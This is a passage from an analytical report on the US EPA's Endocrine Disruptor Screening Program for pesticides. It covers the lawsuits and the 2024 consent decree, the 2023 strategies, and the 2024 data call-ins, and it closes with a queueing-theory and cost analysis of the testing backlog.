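Recommendations 6, 7 and 9 concern internal management, and EPA's announcements do not show whether it carried them out. Of the others, EPA has done best on those that required it to publish a document, although it was usually a year or more late. It has done worst on recommendations 1, 3 and 4, which require it to order tests or justify not ordering them.

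### EPA's defense

EPA objected to the inspector general's draft finding that it had made no "meaningful progress" toward testing all pesticides, but the inspector general kept the phrase in the final evaluation. In its reply, EPA listed the 67 chemicals in the first round of orders, laboratory data on estrogen and androgen receptors for about 500 pesticide chemicals, and some Tier 2 human-health data for hundreds of pesticides used on food. EPA had also based risk assessments for more than 100 pesticides on endocrine-related effects.

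EPA regulated 79 pesticides on endocrine grounds through ordinary licensing, about 7 percent of those it reviewed in the decade before it ordered any EDSP tests.

Center for Food Safety replies that endocrine disruptors can act at doses far below those used in traditional toxicity studies, and that EPA may not replace a program Congress required with one it prefers. The 79 cases do not resolve the scientific objection because they include only the effects that EPA found. EPA could learn how many it missed only through further testing.

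List 1 gives a rough check on the pesticide office's 95 percent claim. EPA recommended a further human-health study for five of the 52 chemicals, so it considered its data adequate for about 90 percent. But it had the Tier 1 results when it made that judgment, and ordinary licensing studies alone might not have been enough. It wanted more wildlife data for 17 of the 52, or a third, so the office's claim is easier to defend for people than for wildlife. EPA also conceded in 2024 that its pesticide decisions had rarely explained whether or how they protected people from endocrine effects as the law requires.

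EPA also argues in its defense that it met its 1999 and 2000 deadlines, the first by beginning to implement the program. The plaintiffs argue that EPA had still not implemented the program in 2022. EPA's reading of the 1999 deadline is plausible, since no laboratory could have validated the tests by then. But the plaintiffs do not need to win that argument, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", even if the law sets no date. The 26 years from 1996 to 2022 are therefore a bigger problem for EPA than the 1999 deadline.

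### The first two lawsuits

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA with six other organizations on August 3, 1999, the day of the implementation deadline. The parties settled the endocrine claim in 2001. The agreement, posted online as EPA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), commits EPA to use "best efforts" to start requiring Tier 1 tests by the end of 2003 and Tier 2 tests by the end of 2004.

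If EPA missed a date, it had to send the plaintiffs a report every six months with its reasons and a new estimate. To seek more than a report, the plaintiffs had to give written notice, meet with EPA, wait up to 60 days and then file a new lawsuit. Both sides agreed that the court could not hold EPA in contempt. The plaintiffs also gave up the right to enforce any earlier dates.

EPA could therefore keep to the agreement, at least arguably, while the program fell years behind. In nine of its 11 updates to NRDC on the estrogen receptor binding assay, EPA pushed back the milestones, by a total of four and a half years. It issued the first Tier 1 orders almost six years late.

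The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine and the animal rights group PETA sued in 2005, also alleging that EPA had failed to implement the program on time. They lost in 2006 because they lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court ruling would probably remedy. According to Center for Food Safety, the plaintiffs had not named any pesticide with unreasonable endocrine effects or any food sprayed with one.

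The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in *Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). It found too little evidence that EPA's inaction had harmed the individual plaintiffs, or that a ruling in their favor would help them. Much of the evidence critics needed was supposed to come from the screening program, but EPA had not yet screened any pesticides.

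### The 2022 lawsuit and the settlement

In December 2022, after EPA had published the List 1 results, six groups sued the agency: Alianza Nacional de Campesinas, an organization of farmworker women; Center for Food Safety; Pesticide Action Network North America; the Rural Coalition; the Center for Environmental Health; and Líderes Campesinas. They named the 18 chemicals that EPA had recommended for Tier 2, the crops that growers sprayed with them, and members who worked with or ate those crops. They asked the court to set a timetable for testing all pesticides, supervise EPA's compliance, and declare that EPA had broken the law.

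This claim to standing was much stronger than the one in 2005, but it could still have failed because EPA does not treat a positive Tier 1 result as a finding that a chemical is an endocrine disruptor. The parties settled without a ruling on standing, so none of the three lawsuits produced a decision on whether EPA had violated section 408(p).

EPA announced its new strategy in October 2023, ten months after the complaint. EPA had promised a strategic plan in 2021 and was already late with it when the groups sued, though Center for Food Safety attributes the agency's renewed activity to the lawsuit. The lawsuit's clearer effect was to add deadlines and public reporting to the plan.

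EPA's *Proposed Partial Settlement Agreement and Consent Decree* (2024) opened the draft terms to public comment that October, and the settlement became final on December 12, 2024. A consent decree is a court order, which generally makes it easier to enforce than a private agreement like the one from 2001. The plaintiffs' summary of the draft, in Center for Food Safety's *Victory! EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), gives these main commitments:

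- EPA will collect and assess endocrine data over five years, during registration review or when it considers new pesticides.
- EPA will complete endocrine assessments for 86 pesticides within ten years.
- Farmworkers will have opportunities to comment on which pesticides should come first.
- EPA will regularly publish the status of its assessments.

The 86 pesticides equal about 7 percent of the number registered in 2020. EPA (2025) describes the final settlement as concerning the effects of conventional active ingredients on human health. Nothing in that description commits EPA to order the wildlife studies it recommended in 2015.

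The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, welcomed the draft settlement in *EPN Comments on Proposed Partial Settlement Agreement and Consent Decree* (2024). It supported a meeting of EPA's outside scientific panel on how to screen for thyroid effects. But it objected that EPA could exempt a pesticide if it expected no estrogen-like effect in humans, regardless of the chemical's effects on androgens or the thyroid. The network also found the duty to publish updates unclear and asked for notices every three months for at least five years.

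The draft also listed a shortfall in congressional funding among the events that could excuse a delay. The network pointed out that a shortfall in the fees EPA collects could have a similar effect. The exception is significant because presidents had repeatedly proposed to defund the program, and a future budget cut could both slow the assessments and give EPA a defense for missing its deadlines.

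EPA began demanding data before the settlement became final. Between September 30 and November 25, 2024, it sent data call-ins to the makers of 24 high-priority pesticides. It also set up a website that lists each notice, the company that received it, and the dates for its response and data. Companies can submit new data, cite existing studies or ask for a waiver. The network warned that EPA had tracked such responses poorly, especially requests for waivers and submissions of published research.

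## The rebuilt program since 2023

The 2024 data call-ins carried out part of a plan EPA published on October 27, 2023. The plan moved endocrine work into ordinary pesticide licensing. EPA now looks for missing data while reviewing a pesticide under FIFRA, demands the data under the same law, and announces its conclusion in the licensing decision. EPA postponed much of what the 1998 policies covered but did not withdraw them. The plan is not binding, and EPA can depart from it without notice.

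### The three strategies

1. EPA deals first with effects on the human estrogen, androgen and thyroid systems, and only for "conventional" active ingredients. These are mostly synthetic chemicals, as opposed to antimicrobials, which kill microbes, and biopesticides, such as insect pheromones.
2. EPA uses the studies it already has before it asks for new ones.
3. EPA phases any new demands into registration review, starting with 30 high-priority cases.

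EPA also defined three ways to finish reviewing a pesticide. It can exempt the ingredient, as it did with citric acid in 2023. It can base the safety limit on a hormonal effect if that is the most sensitive effect, as with the insecticide fipronil, whose limits are mostly based on thyroid damage. Or it can find, much as in the 2015 reviews, that a limit based on another harm is already strict enough to prevent any hormonal effects.

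### Tier 2 without Tier 1

In 1998, the year it founded the program, EPA updated its guideline for the two-generation reproduction study in rats, and soon afterward it required the updated study for every new conventional ingredient. Tier 2 would have required the same study for human estrogen and androgen effects. Companies were therefore submitting Tier 2 data under the licensing law while EPA was still validating Tier 1, the screen meant to spare most chemicals the expensive Tier 2 studies.

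EPA now treats an adequate study of this kind, or the newer extended one-generation study, as sufficient for estrogen and androgen. If it has either, it will ask for Tier 1 data only in exceptional cases, such as when the result is ambiguous. EPA justifies this by its 1998 rule that a negative Tier 2 result overrides a positive Tier 1 result. Tier 1 screening would also save no money in these cases, because it saves money only by avoiding Tier 2 studies and the company has already done one.

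EPA rejects an application for a new conventional pesticide as incomplete if it lacks one of these studies or equivalent data. The applicant can't sell the product in the meantime, so it has a strong incentive to supply the data.

Older pesticides without a modern study still go through a version of Tier 1. The ToxCast models replace four of the 11 assays, and the fish and tadpole assays are left out because the program now focuses on humans. That leaves five: steroidogenesis, aromatase, Hershberger, and the male and female pubertal assays. A company can run these five or go straight to a Tier 2 reproduction study.

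If chemicals need Tier 2 testing as often as those on List 1 did, screening first saves money if it costs less than about 65 percent as much as Tier 2. A larger share of the first priority group will probably need Tier 2, because those chemicals have already tested positive in ToxCast. If 70 percent did, screening would have to cost less than 30 percent as much as Tier 2 to save money, and many companies would do better to skip the screen.

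EPA also expected to put a conditional Tier 2 requirement in the same notice as the Tier 1 demand. After the first round, nothing followed a positive result unless managers issued another demand, and they issued none for wildlife. With a conditional requirement, the legal demand already exists when the results arrive, though EPA's scientists still have to decide whether the results trigger it.

### The thyroid exception

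The updated two-generation study is not enough to evaluate a chemical's thyroid effects. EPA accepts two other studies as generally sufficient for this: the comparative thyroid assay, which it developed from guidance issued in 2005, and an extended one-generation study that includes thyroid measurements. Both use many animals, and few laboratories can do them properly. One difficulty is measuring hormones in the tiny blood samples available from very young rats.

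EPA therefore doesn't demand either study routinely. It starts with the ordinary long-term toxicity studies, which usually record the thyroid's weight and its appearance under a microscope. If these show no damage, EPA concludes it needs nothing more. If they do, an internal council considers whether to ask for a thyroid study.

The Environmental Protection Network did not fully accept this. The two-generation guideline does not require measurements of thyroid hormone or of the pituitary hormone that controls it, so EPA may lack thyroid data on the 82 pesticide cases that rely on that study. The network recommended a comparative thyroid assay for each of them unless EPA had adequate data from elsewhere. EPA had already argued that rats are a sensitive model for the human thyroid, so a lack of damage in rats is strong evidence of safety. That argument is reasonable for adult animals but weaker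 for the fetus and newborn, which the comparative assay was designed to cover. The weedkiller DCPA is a recent example of a pesticide that mainly endangered the fetal thyroid.

International guidelines for 28-day and 90-day rat studies have included thyroid hormone measurements since 2018, which should eventually help. But companies may follow EPA's own guidelines, which do not require them, and as of 2023 most new applications did not use the 2018 versions.

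EPA expected to bring a revised thyroid testing approach to its outside scientific panel in 2025. Its program page, updated in August 2026, lists no panel report or revised thyroid framework and still presents the 2023 strategies as the current plan.

### How EPA sorted the pesticides

In August 2023 EPA had 459 conventional pesticide cases in registration review with neither a final decision nor an endocrine decision. A case usually covers one active ingredient but can cover several related ones. EPA had exempted seven cases and was handling 49 from List 1 separately, which left 403. It had a modern reproduction study for 86 of these and none for the other 317. It grouped those 317 by their ToxCast scores.

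| Cases | Number | EPA's plan in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modern reproduction study available | 86 | Decide on estrogen and androgen effects from existing data |
| Group 1: positive ToxCast score | 30 | Begin issuing data call-ins in spring 2024 |
| Group 2: no ToxCast score | 126 | Begin drafting data call-ins in 2025 |
| Group 3: negative ToxCast score | 161 | Identify and demand any missing data during registration review |
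| Total | 403 | |

EPA chose the Group 1 chemicals for signs of hormonal activity, whereas it had chosen List 1 by exposure. A chemical needed a score of at least 0.1 for either receptor, according to Exponent's *EPA's call for testing expected to reach beyond 30 identified chemicals* (2024), a briefing from a consultancy that advises pesticide companies.

Of the 191 cases with scores, 30 (about 16 percent) were positive. If the same share held in Group 2, about 20 of its 126 cases would belong in Group 1. The true number may well be lower, because Group 2 includes copper salts, sulfur, soap and several gases as well as more typical pesticides such as dicamba and paraquat. The Environmental Protection Network suggested finding out directly by running the Group 2 chemicals through fast receptor assays, but warned that some of the original ToxCast assays might no longer be on the market.

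EPA gives Group 3 chemicals low priority based on ToxCast models, which miss effects on hormone production and the thyroid. Fipronil is in Group 3 even though EPA uses it as its example of a pesticide with thyroid effects. EPA already knew about these effects and had set limits accordingly. But for a less well-studied chemical, placement in Group 3 does not show whether it affects the thyroid.

Some of these pesticides have been waiting since the first round. Aldicarb and dichlorvos, now in Group 3, and methiocarb, now in Group 2, were among the pesticides that EPA dropped from the draft of List 1.

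EPA updated the sorting on September 11, 2024, with a new list of ingredients for which it had adequate estrogen and androgen data. It had placed the weedkiller acetochlor in Group 1, its top priority group, for lack of an adequate reproduction study. According to EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Data Call-In (DCI) Notices*, the agency later dropped acetochlor from the group because it already had such a study, which it had reviewed before it announced the strategies. EPA had warned that its numbers were approximate, but this case suggests that a careful search of old submissions could shorten the list further.

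The agency also left out dicloran, whose maker was cancelling it, and fenitrothion, which has no US registration. Fenitrothion does have import tolerances, so imported food may legally contain residues of it. The Environmental Protection Network had argued that section 408(p) covers such chemicals and asked EPA to decide when it would assess them. Propanil and zoxamide also left Group 1, probably because of the September update.

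### The first data call-ins

EPA sent the Group 1 data call-ins about six months later than planned. They covered 24 chemicals, counting imazalil and imazalil sulfate separately. The status table lists four more (emamectin benzoate, prodiamine, triflumizole and triticonazole) with their makers' names but no notice.

Companies had 90 days to respond after acknowledging receipt. The table below counts a chemical once under each answer that any company gave for it, so the figures add up to more than 24.

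| Answer | Chemicals |
| --- | --- |
| Ask EPA to waive some or all of the data | 18 |
| Submit or cite an existing study | 12 |
| Offer or agree to share costs | 8 |
| Develop new data | 6 |
| Cancel a registration | 5 |

The six chemicals for which companies have promised new data are dimethomorph, fenbuconazole, pendimethalin, prallethrin, rotenone and tetraconazole. For three of them, a company also asked for a waiver, so the new studies may not cover everything EPA requested. For 15 of the 24 chemicals, at least one company asked for a waiver and none had promised new data.

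Companies chose to cancel registrations in five cases, but only bromuconazole seems likely to leave the market altogether, because its sole recipient chose to cancel. In the other four cases, some companies kept their registrations.

The disinfectant DDAC shows that the program can still generate a lot of paperwork. The strategies cover DDAC because it has uses other than as an antimicrobial, and EPA sent notices to dozens of companies, including the makers of household cleaners. Most claimed the exemption for companies that buy the ingredient from another registrant. Several others offered to share the cost of testing, but the table does not yet list anyone as developing the data, though the companies may still agree on who will do it.

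The table has entries from as late as March 2025 but no ruling on any waiver request. An internal group, the Endocrine Disruptor Science Policy Council, advises EPA on whether it needs more data, and EPA says the council may also help review companies' objections to testing. The waiver decisions will largely determine what Group 1 produces. If EPA grants most of the requests, the program could finish with many of these chemicals quickly but get very little new data. That would be fine where the existing studies are good, but outsiders could judge whether they are only if EPA published its reasons for granting the waivers.

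In 2009, EPA encouraged companies to submit existing data but, in the view of the consultancy Exponent, was then restrictive about accepting them. Exponent expected the agency to be more willing to accept such data this time. The firm sells help with these submissions, but its prediction fits EPA's stated strategy of using existing data first.

The remaining data are due four years after each notice, between September and November 2028, whereas companies had two years for Tier 1 in the first round. The extra time may reflect the shortage of laboratories, or the option of doing a longer Tier 2 study instead. The first new studies from the rebuilt program may arrive 32 years after Congress ordered the screening.

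### Groups 2 and 3 in March 2026

EPA has done much less on the other 287 cases. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists the agency's actions as of March 31, 2026. EPA had issued one data call-in, to Valent USA on January 26, 2026, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. It had found sufficient data on the insect repellent DEET and the plant growth regulators 4-CPA and ancymidol. It had exempted propionic acid and urea sulfate, and moved soap salts to the biopesticide program. The document's table gives no status for the more than 200 other chemicals.

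EPA built these tables to report progress, and after two and a half years it had reported progress on only seven chemicals. A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody at the agency has looked at the chemical.

EPA has also changed its plan for Group 2. In 2023, it called these chemicals high priorities because it had no receptor data on them, and it expected to start drafting their data call-ins in 2025. By 2026, it generally expected to examine them and issue any call-ins through scheduled registration review. It plans the same for Group 3, so in practice a Group 2 chemical now has little or no priority over one that has already tested negative.

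### The registration review deadline

Linking endocrine decisions to registration review gives them a timetable, but the reviews are far behind. The original deadline for the 726 cases that EPA registered before October 2007 was October 1, 2022. As that date approached, EPA announced that pesticides with unfinished reviews could stay on the market. The deadline then moved to October 2026, when 63 newer cases were also due.

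EPA reports draft risk assessments for 90 percent of the 789 cases. In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said that only about 150 of the 726 older cases had final decisions, and most of those were for antimicrobials and other pesticides outside the conventional group. EPA blames the delay on work on disinfectants during the COVID-19 pandemic, late data from companies, lawsuits, the complexity of the remaining pesticides, and its duties under the Endangered Species Act.

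EPA was still completing cases days before the deadline, releasing its final decision on 4-CPA on September 28 (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). But to meet the deadline for every case, it would have had to complete more than 570 in about six months, after completing about 150 in the previous 19 years. It almost certainly missed the deadline for most of them. A farm bill before Congress in April would have moved the deadline to 2031, but it is unclear whether that provision became law.

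The endocrine plan could not have met the 2026 deadline in any case. EPA wants each final decision to include an endocrine decision, but it gave Group 1 companies until late 2028 to submit their data. Most of Group 3 has a similar problem. About 154 of its 161 cases were due in October 2026. EPA normally asks for data before the draft risk assessment, but these cases had generally passed that stage by 2023. EPA planned to reconsider their data needs in a new work plan and delay their final decisions until it had the results.

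In the meantime, EPA can issue an interim decision that settles other risks and leaves the endocrine question open. EPA's *Upcoming Registration Review Actions*, in a version that appears to date from mid-2024, scheduled an interim decision on the rat poison chlorophacinone for fiscal 2025 and one on the weedkiller bensulide for fiscal 2027. The endocrine data on both are due in the fall of 2028. Farmers and the public get the other protections sooner, but once the interim decision is out, there is less pressure to finish the endocrine assessment.

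### Whether the narrower scope is worth it

The best argument for the new plan is that EPA and the laboratories had limited capacity. EPA worried that requiring tests on hundreds of pesticides at once would overwhelm the laboratories, and said it lacked the staff and money to check every case for missing data immediately. Exponent also expected a shortage of laboratory capacity, which growing demand for endocrine tests in Europe would worsen.

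Laboratories interpret the pubertal assays partly by comparing the results with those of untreated animals in their other recent studies, which show how much the timing of puberty and organ weights vary naturally. Exponent points out that laboratories have not run these assays regularly since the first round, so they lack recent data for comparison. Long pauses in the program have therefore made the tests harder to interpret when it resumes, whereas a small, steady flow of tests would have kept the laboratories in practice.

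Avoiding duplicate tests is also sensible. If a good two-generation study already shows how a pesticide affects reproduction, five more assays would use more rats without changing the decision.

The Environmental Protection Network thought the plan's priorities were generally right, given EPA's experience that choosing chemicals, issuing demands and reviewing data had overwhelmed its resources. Its objections were mostly to exclusions that would cost little to reverse:

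- EPA left out new inert ingredients, although it receives only a few applications for them each year and could require endocrine data with each one.
- EPA left out antimicrobials because their uses and chemistry vary so widely. The network replied that conventional pesticides vary at least as much, and that one common antimicrobial, triclosan, is a known endocrine disruptor.
- EPA put off most wildlife work, although it already searches the published literature during registration review and could include hormonal effects on wildlife in those searches.
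- EPA did not mention its power to test drinking water contaminants, even though some Group 1 pesticides appear to qualify as such.

These are good suggestions, and the one about new inert ingredients seems especially strong. Existing inert ingredients are a much bigger job because there are thousands of them and, as the first round showed, each can involve many companies. It makes sense for them to come after active ingredients, which are designed to be biologically active and are usually more toxic.

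The plan's most serious omission is wildlife. When the program began, the evidence of harm was stronger for wildlife than for people. EPA has already screened the 17 List 1 chemicals that still need wildlife studies, so it could order those studies without any new sorting or screening. The thyroid gap is harder to fix because EPA has no fast thyroid screen for ranking chemicals, but that gap affects human health, which the plan is supposed to put first.

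The narrower scope is easier to defend as a way to set priorities than as a permanent limit, but so far EPA has set no dates for most of the work it postponed. Narrowing the program was also supposed to speed up the remaining work. The 24 data call-ins were real progress compared with the previous decade, when EPA ordered no Tier 1 tests on a new list of pesticides. But EPA issued all 24 within two months in 2024, and its tables show only one more by the end of March 2026.

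## Measuring the backlog as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can help show whether EPA could ever have caught up at its existing pace. The arrival rate is the number of cases that join the line each year. Capacity is the most cases a stage can finish in a year, and throughput is the number it actually finishes. Waiting time is how long a case stays in the line.

### Little's law

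In a stable system, the average number of cases (*L*) equals the arrival rate (*λ*) times the average time each case spends in the system (*W*):

*L* = *λW*

Under Little's law, the average number of pesticides in screening equals the number entering each year multiplied by the average number of years each one takes. *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory*, a textbook chapter, describes the law as one of the best-known results in queueing theory. Suppose 20 pesticides enter screening each year and each takes 5.7 years, the time from EPA's first List 1 orders to its results. About 114 pesticides would then be in screening at any time, more than twice as many as EPA put through Tier 1 in its only full round.

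*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains the law through total waiting time. Each case in the line adds one to the count while it accumulates waiting time. Let *A* be the total time that *N* cases spend waiting during a period of length *T*. Dividing *A* by *T* gives the average number in the line, *L*, and dividing *A* by *N* gives the average wait, *W*. So *L* = *A*/*T* = (*N*/*T*) × (*A*/*N*) = *λW*. The order in which the cases leave does not affect this result.

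The long-run version of the law requires the arrival rate and the average wait to settle at finite values. If cases keep arriving faster than they leave, the backlog grows without limit, and in a first-come, first-served line each new case waits longer than the one before. The average wait never settles, so the law can't predict it.

A version of Little's law for a fixed period is still exact, but it counts only the waiting within that period. Little calls this "the measurement business, not the forecasting business". The number of registered pesticides rose from 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020. If the number rose steadily and 52 chemicals left the queue in mid-2015, the total wait over those 21 years was about 22,900 pesticide-years, or 17 years per pesticide. But 1,263 of the 1,315 were still waiting at the end, so the average wait to the end of screening will be much longer.

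### How fast the backlog grew

Comparing arrivals with throughput is more useful for a growing backlog. If the backlog starts at *B* chemicals, *λ* more arrive each year, and EPA screens *μ* a year, the backlog after *t* years is *B* + (*λ* − *μ*)*t*. It shrinks only if *μ* is greater than *λ*, and then takes *B*/(*μ* − *λ*) years to clear.

EPA screened 52 chemicals in 5.7 years, or about nine a year. The number of registered pesticides grew by about 20 a year, so even if EPA had kept up the List 1 pace, the backlog would have grown by about 11 a year. The backlog actually grew by an average of about 18 a year, because EPA completed no Tier 1 screening outside List 1. The EPA Office of Inspector General also concluded that testing was too slow to keep up with registrations, and wrote of an "ever-growing backlog".

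The table shows how long EPA would need to clear the 1,263 pesticides still unscreened in 2020.

| Chemicals screened per year | Years with no new pesticides | Years with 20 new pesticides a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 (the List 1 pace) | 138 | Never |
| 25 (a likely reading of the House committee's 2010 instruction) | 51 | About 265 |
| 50 | 25 | 42 |
| 105 | 12 | 15 |

To finish within one 15-year registration review cycle, EPA would have to screen about 105 chemicals a year, more than 11 times the List 1 pace. If each still took 5.7 years, about 600 would be in progress at once.

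These figures cover only pesticides. In their 2015 presentation, Cowles and Dix warned that at the current pace it "could take decades" to screen the 10,000 chemicals the program might cover. On their last slide they called the work a "multi-century project". The second description is closer, since at nine chemicals a year the work would take about 1,100 years.

### How reliable the projections are

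The arrival rate is the least reliable number in these calculations. The 1999 count of 890 is close to EPA's 1998 estimate of roughly 900 active ingredients. The 2020 count of 1,315 pesticides, out of the program's roughly 10,000 chemicals, came from senior EPA staff. It may include more than active ingredients, because the law firm Bergeson & Campbell counted only about 1,000 of those among the same chemicals.

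If 1,000 is the right number to compare with 890, the number of pesticides grew by only five a year. Screening 25 a year would then clear the backlog in about 48 years instead of 265, and even the List 1 pace would clear it in roughly 240 years. The List 1 pace was far too slow either way, but the claim that the backlog would have grown at that pace depends on whether the two counts are comparable.

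The 265-year figure is also very sensitive to small changes in its inputs, because it is the backlog divided by the small difference between 25 and 20. With 15 new pesticides a year it falls to 126 years, and with 24 it rises to more than 1,200. The 51-year figure is more robust, but it assumes that no new pesticides arrive.

Some smaller problems partly offset one another. The growth of 20 a year is a net figure, so it leaves out pesticides that entered the market and were later withdrawn. The 52 screened chemicals include two inert ingredients, which may not belong in the pesticide count. The backlog leaves out thousands of other inert ingredients that section 408(p) also covers.

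Laboratories could have tested List 2 while EPA reviewed List 1, but the nine-a-year figure does not account for this overlap. Cowles and Dix give dates for each stage of EPA's review, which can be used to calculate how many chemicals a year each stage could handle if it ran continuously.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Chemicals per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of existing data that companies cited | January–December 2010 | 12 | 52 |
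| Evaluation of individual assays | January 2012–October 2013 | 22 | 28 |
| Weight-of-evidence assessments | November 2013–December 2014 | 14 | 45 |
| Checking and revision | January–June 2015 | 6 | 104 |

With a separate team for each stage, EPA could have reviewed about 28 chemicals a year, the rate of the slowest stage. One team doing all four stages in turn would have taken 54 months to review 52 chemicals, or about 12 a year. EPA's capacity was probably between these two rates, because staff from the same two divisions worked on both the assay evaluations and the weight-of-evidence assessments. Screening 25 chemicals a year would have been ambitious but plausible, provided the laboratories could keep up.

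### Whether screening first saves money

Screening chemicals in Tier 1 first saves money only if Tier 1 costs less than (1 − *p*) times as much as Tier 2, where *p* is the share of chemicals that go on to Tier 2. At the List 1 rate of 18 in 52, Tier 1 must cost less than about 65 percent as much as Tier 2.

The original plan was well within this limit. EPA's *Estimated Costs per Chemical for Tier 1 Screening* (2015) reproduces costs from a May 1998 survey: $221,800 to $373,600 per chemical for Tier 1 and $1,249,500 for a full Tier 2 battery. Tier 1 would have cost 18 to 30 percent as much as Tier 2.

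Tier 1 turned out to be much more expensive than estimated in 1998. The battery grew from eight assays to 11, and some prices rose. The frog assay, for example, went from $22,200 to about $82,100 in a 2009 market study. That study put the whole battery at $595,698, according to EPA's *Attachment F EDSP ICR Renewal* (2012).

EPA's May 2026 price list gives average costs for all 11 assays and for the four main Tier 2 studies: the rat reproduction study ($560,400), the quail test ($471,300), the medaka test ($447,700) and the larval amphibian test ($363,000). Screening first saves money only if the share of chemicals that go on to Tier 2 stays below the limit in the last column of the table below.

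| Tests compared, 2026 prices | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 as a share of Tier 2 | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 11 assays and all four studies | $858,100 | $1,842,400 | 47% | 53% |
| Fish and frog assays; three wildlife studies | $278,400 | $1,282,000 | 22% | 78% |
| Nine other assays; rat study | $579,700 | $560,400 | 103% | None |
| Five assays in the rebuilt program; rat study | $418,000 | $560,400 | 75% | 25% |

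Screening first still saves the program money overall. At the List 1 rate, it would cost about $1.5 million per chemical on average, 19 percent less than running all four Tier 2 studies on every chemical.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the wildlife tests. EPA recommended wildlife studies for 17 of the 52 chemicals, or 33 percent, far below the break-even share of 78 percent. For human health, the nine original assays cost more than the rat study they were meant to make unnecessary, even if every chemical tests negative. The assays also provide thyroid data that the rat study lacks, so the two are not perfect substitutes.

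The five assays in the rebuilt program save money only if a quarter or fewer of the chemicals need the rat study. On List 1, EPA recommended a human-health study for five of 52 chemicals, or about 10 percent. The share will probably be higher for the Group 1 pesticides, which have already tested positive in ToxCast.

In practice, EPA recommended only the Tier 2 studies that seemed relevant to each chemical, which makes screening first look better. At 2026 prices, a full Tier 1 battery for all 52 chemicals would cost $44.6 million, though companies spent less where EPA accepted existing data. The 18 wildlife studies that EPA recommended for List 1 after this screening, but never ordered, would add about $7.6 million, or about a sixth of the full Tier 1 cost.

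The inequality also assumes that the screen catches every chemical that needs Tier 2. EPA's *Response to Comments on the Public Review Draft of the ICR* discusses checking this by comparing Tier 1 with Tier 2 results after the first 50 to 100 chemicals. EPA could not do this for wildlife because it had ordered none of the Tier 2 tests. It would also have needed to run Tier 2 tests on some chemicals that had passed Tier 1, to find any disruptors that the screen had missed.

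### What a faster screen does to Tier 2

Speeding up Tier 1 also sends more work to Tier 2. To keep its backlog from growing, Tier 2 must be able to handle at least *p* times Tier 1's output. At the List 1 rate, screening nine chemicals a year sends about three to Tier 2, and screening 105 sends about 36. If each chemical spent four years in Tier 2, the time EPA allowed for data in its 2024 notices, about 145 would be in progress at once at the faster rate. If Tier 2 could finish only five a year, its backlog would grow by 31 a year, which would cancel much of the benefit of faster screening.

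With ToxCast, the wait has similarly moved to the next step. The models let EPA sort 191 pesticide cases without ordering new tests, but the data it then demanded on the first group are not due until late 2028.

The Tier 2 queue can also look stable when no chemicals are moving through it. The queue of 17 List 1 chemicals awaiting wildlife decisions hasn't grown since June 2015, because EPA has sent no new batch through the full Tier 1 battery. No chemical has clearly left the queue either, so the wait had reached almost 11 years by March 2026.

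### Why ToxCast flagged a smaller share

ToxCast flagged 30 of the 191 cases, or 16 percent, compared with the 35 percent of List 1 chemicals that EPA recommended for Tier 2. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups were random samples, their 95 percent confidence intervals would not overlap, at about 11 to 22 percent for ToxCast and 23 to 48 percent for List 1.

The main reason is that the two percentages measure different things. The ToxCast models detect only direct effects on two receptors. The Tier 1 battery covers much more, including the thyroid, and all 18 chemicals that EPA recommended for Tier 2 had shown signs of thyroid interaction.

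The percentages also come from different points in the process. The 16 percent is the share with a positive model score before anyone has reviewed the other evidence, while the 35 percent is the List 1 share that remained after that review. The List 1 share before review was 62 percent, so the gap between the two screens is wider when both are measured at that stage.

Finally, the chemicals were different. EPA chose List 1 for widespread exposure, while the 191 cases exclude List 1, pesticides with a modern reproduction study, and any without a ToxCast score. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. The 16 percent figure is a poor guide to how much Tier 2 work to expect. It is probably too low for a program that covers the thyroid and wildlife, but some of the 30 may need no Tier 2 study.

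### Limited capacity and missing decisions

Queueing models usually assume that a stage keeps working as long as cases are waiting, so in these models a case waits only because the people or laboratories that could handle it are busy with others. More staff or laboratories would shorten this capacity delay. Decision delay occurs when a case waits because someone with the authority to move it forward has not decided whether to do so, and adding capacity at later stages does not shorten it.

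Much of the 5.7 years that List 1 took looks like capacity delay. Laboratories ran unfamiliar tests, and EPA's scientists then completed 504 assay evaluations and 52 assessments. Capacity delay may also explain the first two years of List 2, from June 2013 to June 2015, when the scientists who would have reviewed its data were still busy with List 1.

It works much less well after June 2015. Sending a demand for data takes little staff time. EPA's *2015 Revised General Methodology and Assumptions Used to Estimate Paperwork Response Burden*, which the agency updated in February 2025, estimates that each data call-in for registration review takes agency staff about 45 hours and costs $4,232. This includes drafting the notice and answering companies' questions, but almost no scientific review.

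At that rate, demands for all 41 List 2 pesticides would have taken about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Demands for the 17 chemicals that needed wildlife studies would have taken less than five months. These estimates are rough because test orders under section 408(p) follow a different procedure and may take longer. But for the wildlife studies, EPA's scientists had already done the hardest part, deciding which chemicals needed which tests.

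Reviewing the results would have added a manageable amount of time. The same EPA document allows about 290 hours to evaluate a data submission in an older pesticide program. At that pace, reviewing 18 wildlife studies would take about two and a half staff years. Even if each study took three times as long, the review workload would not easily explain a decade without orders.

The staffing shortage likewise explains only part of the backlog. If EPA had employed the seven people it could afford instead of four, and output had risen in proportion, the List 1 pace would have increased from nine chemicals a year to 16, still fewer than the estimated 20 new pesticides. EPA's output for List 2 and the wildlife tests was zero, so a proportional increase would have left it at zero. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the office's previous leaders "did not make the necessary decisions" to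 issue the orders.

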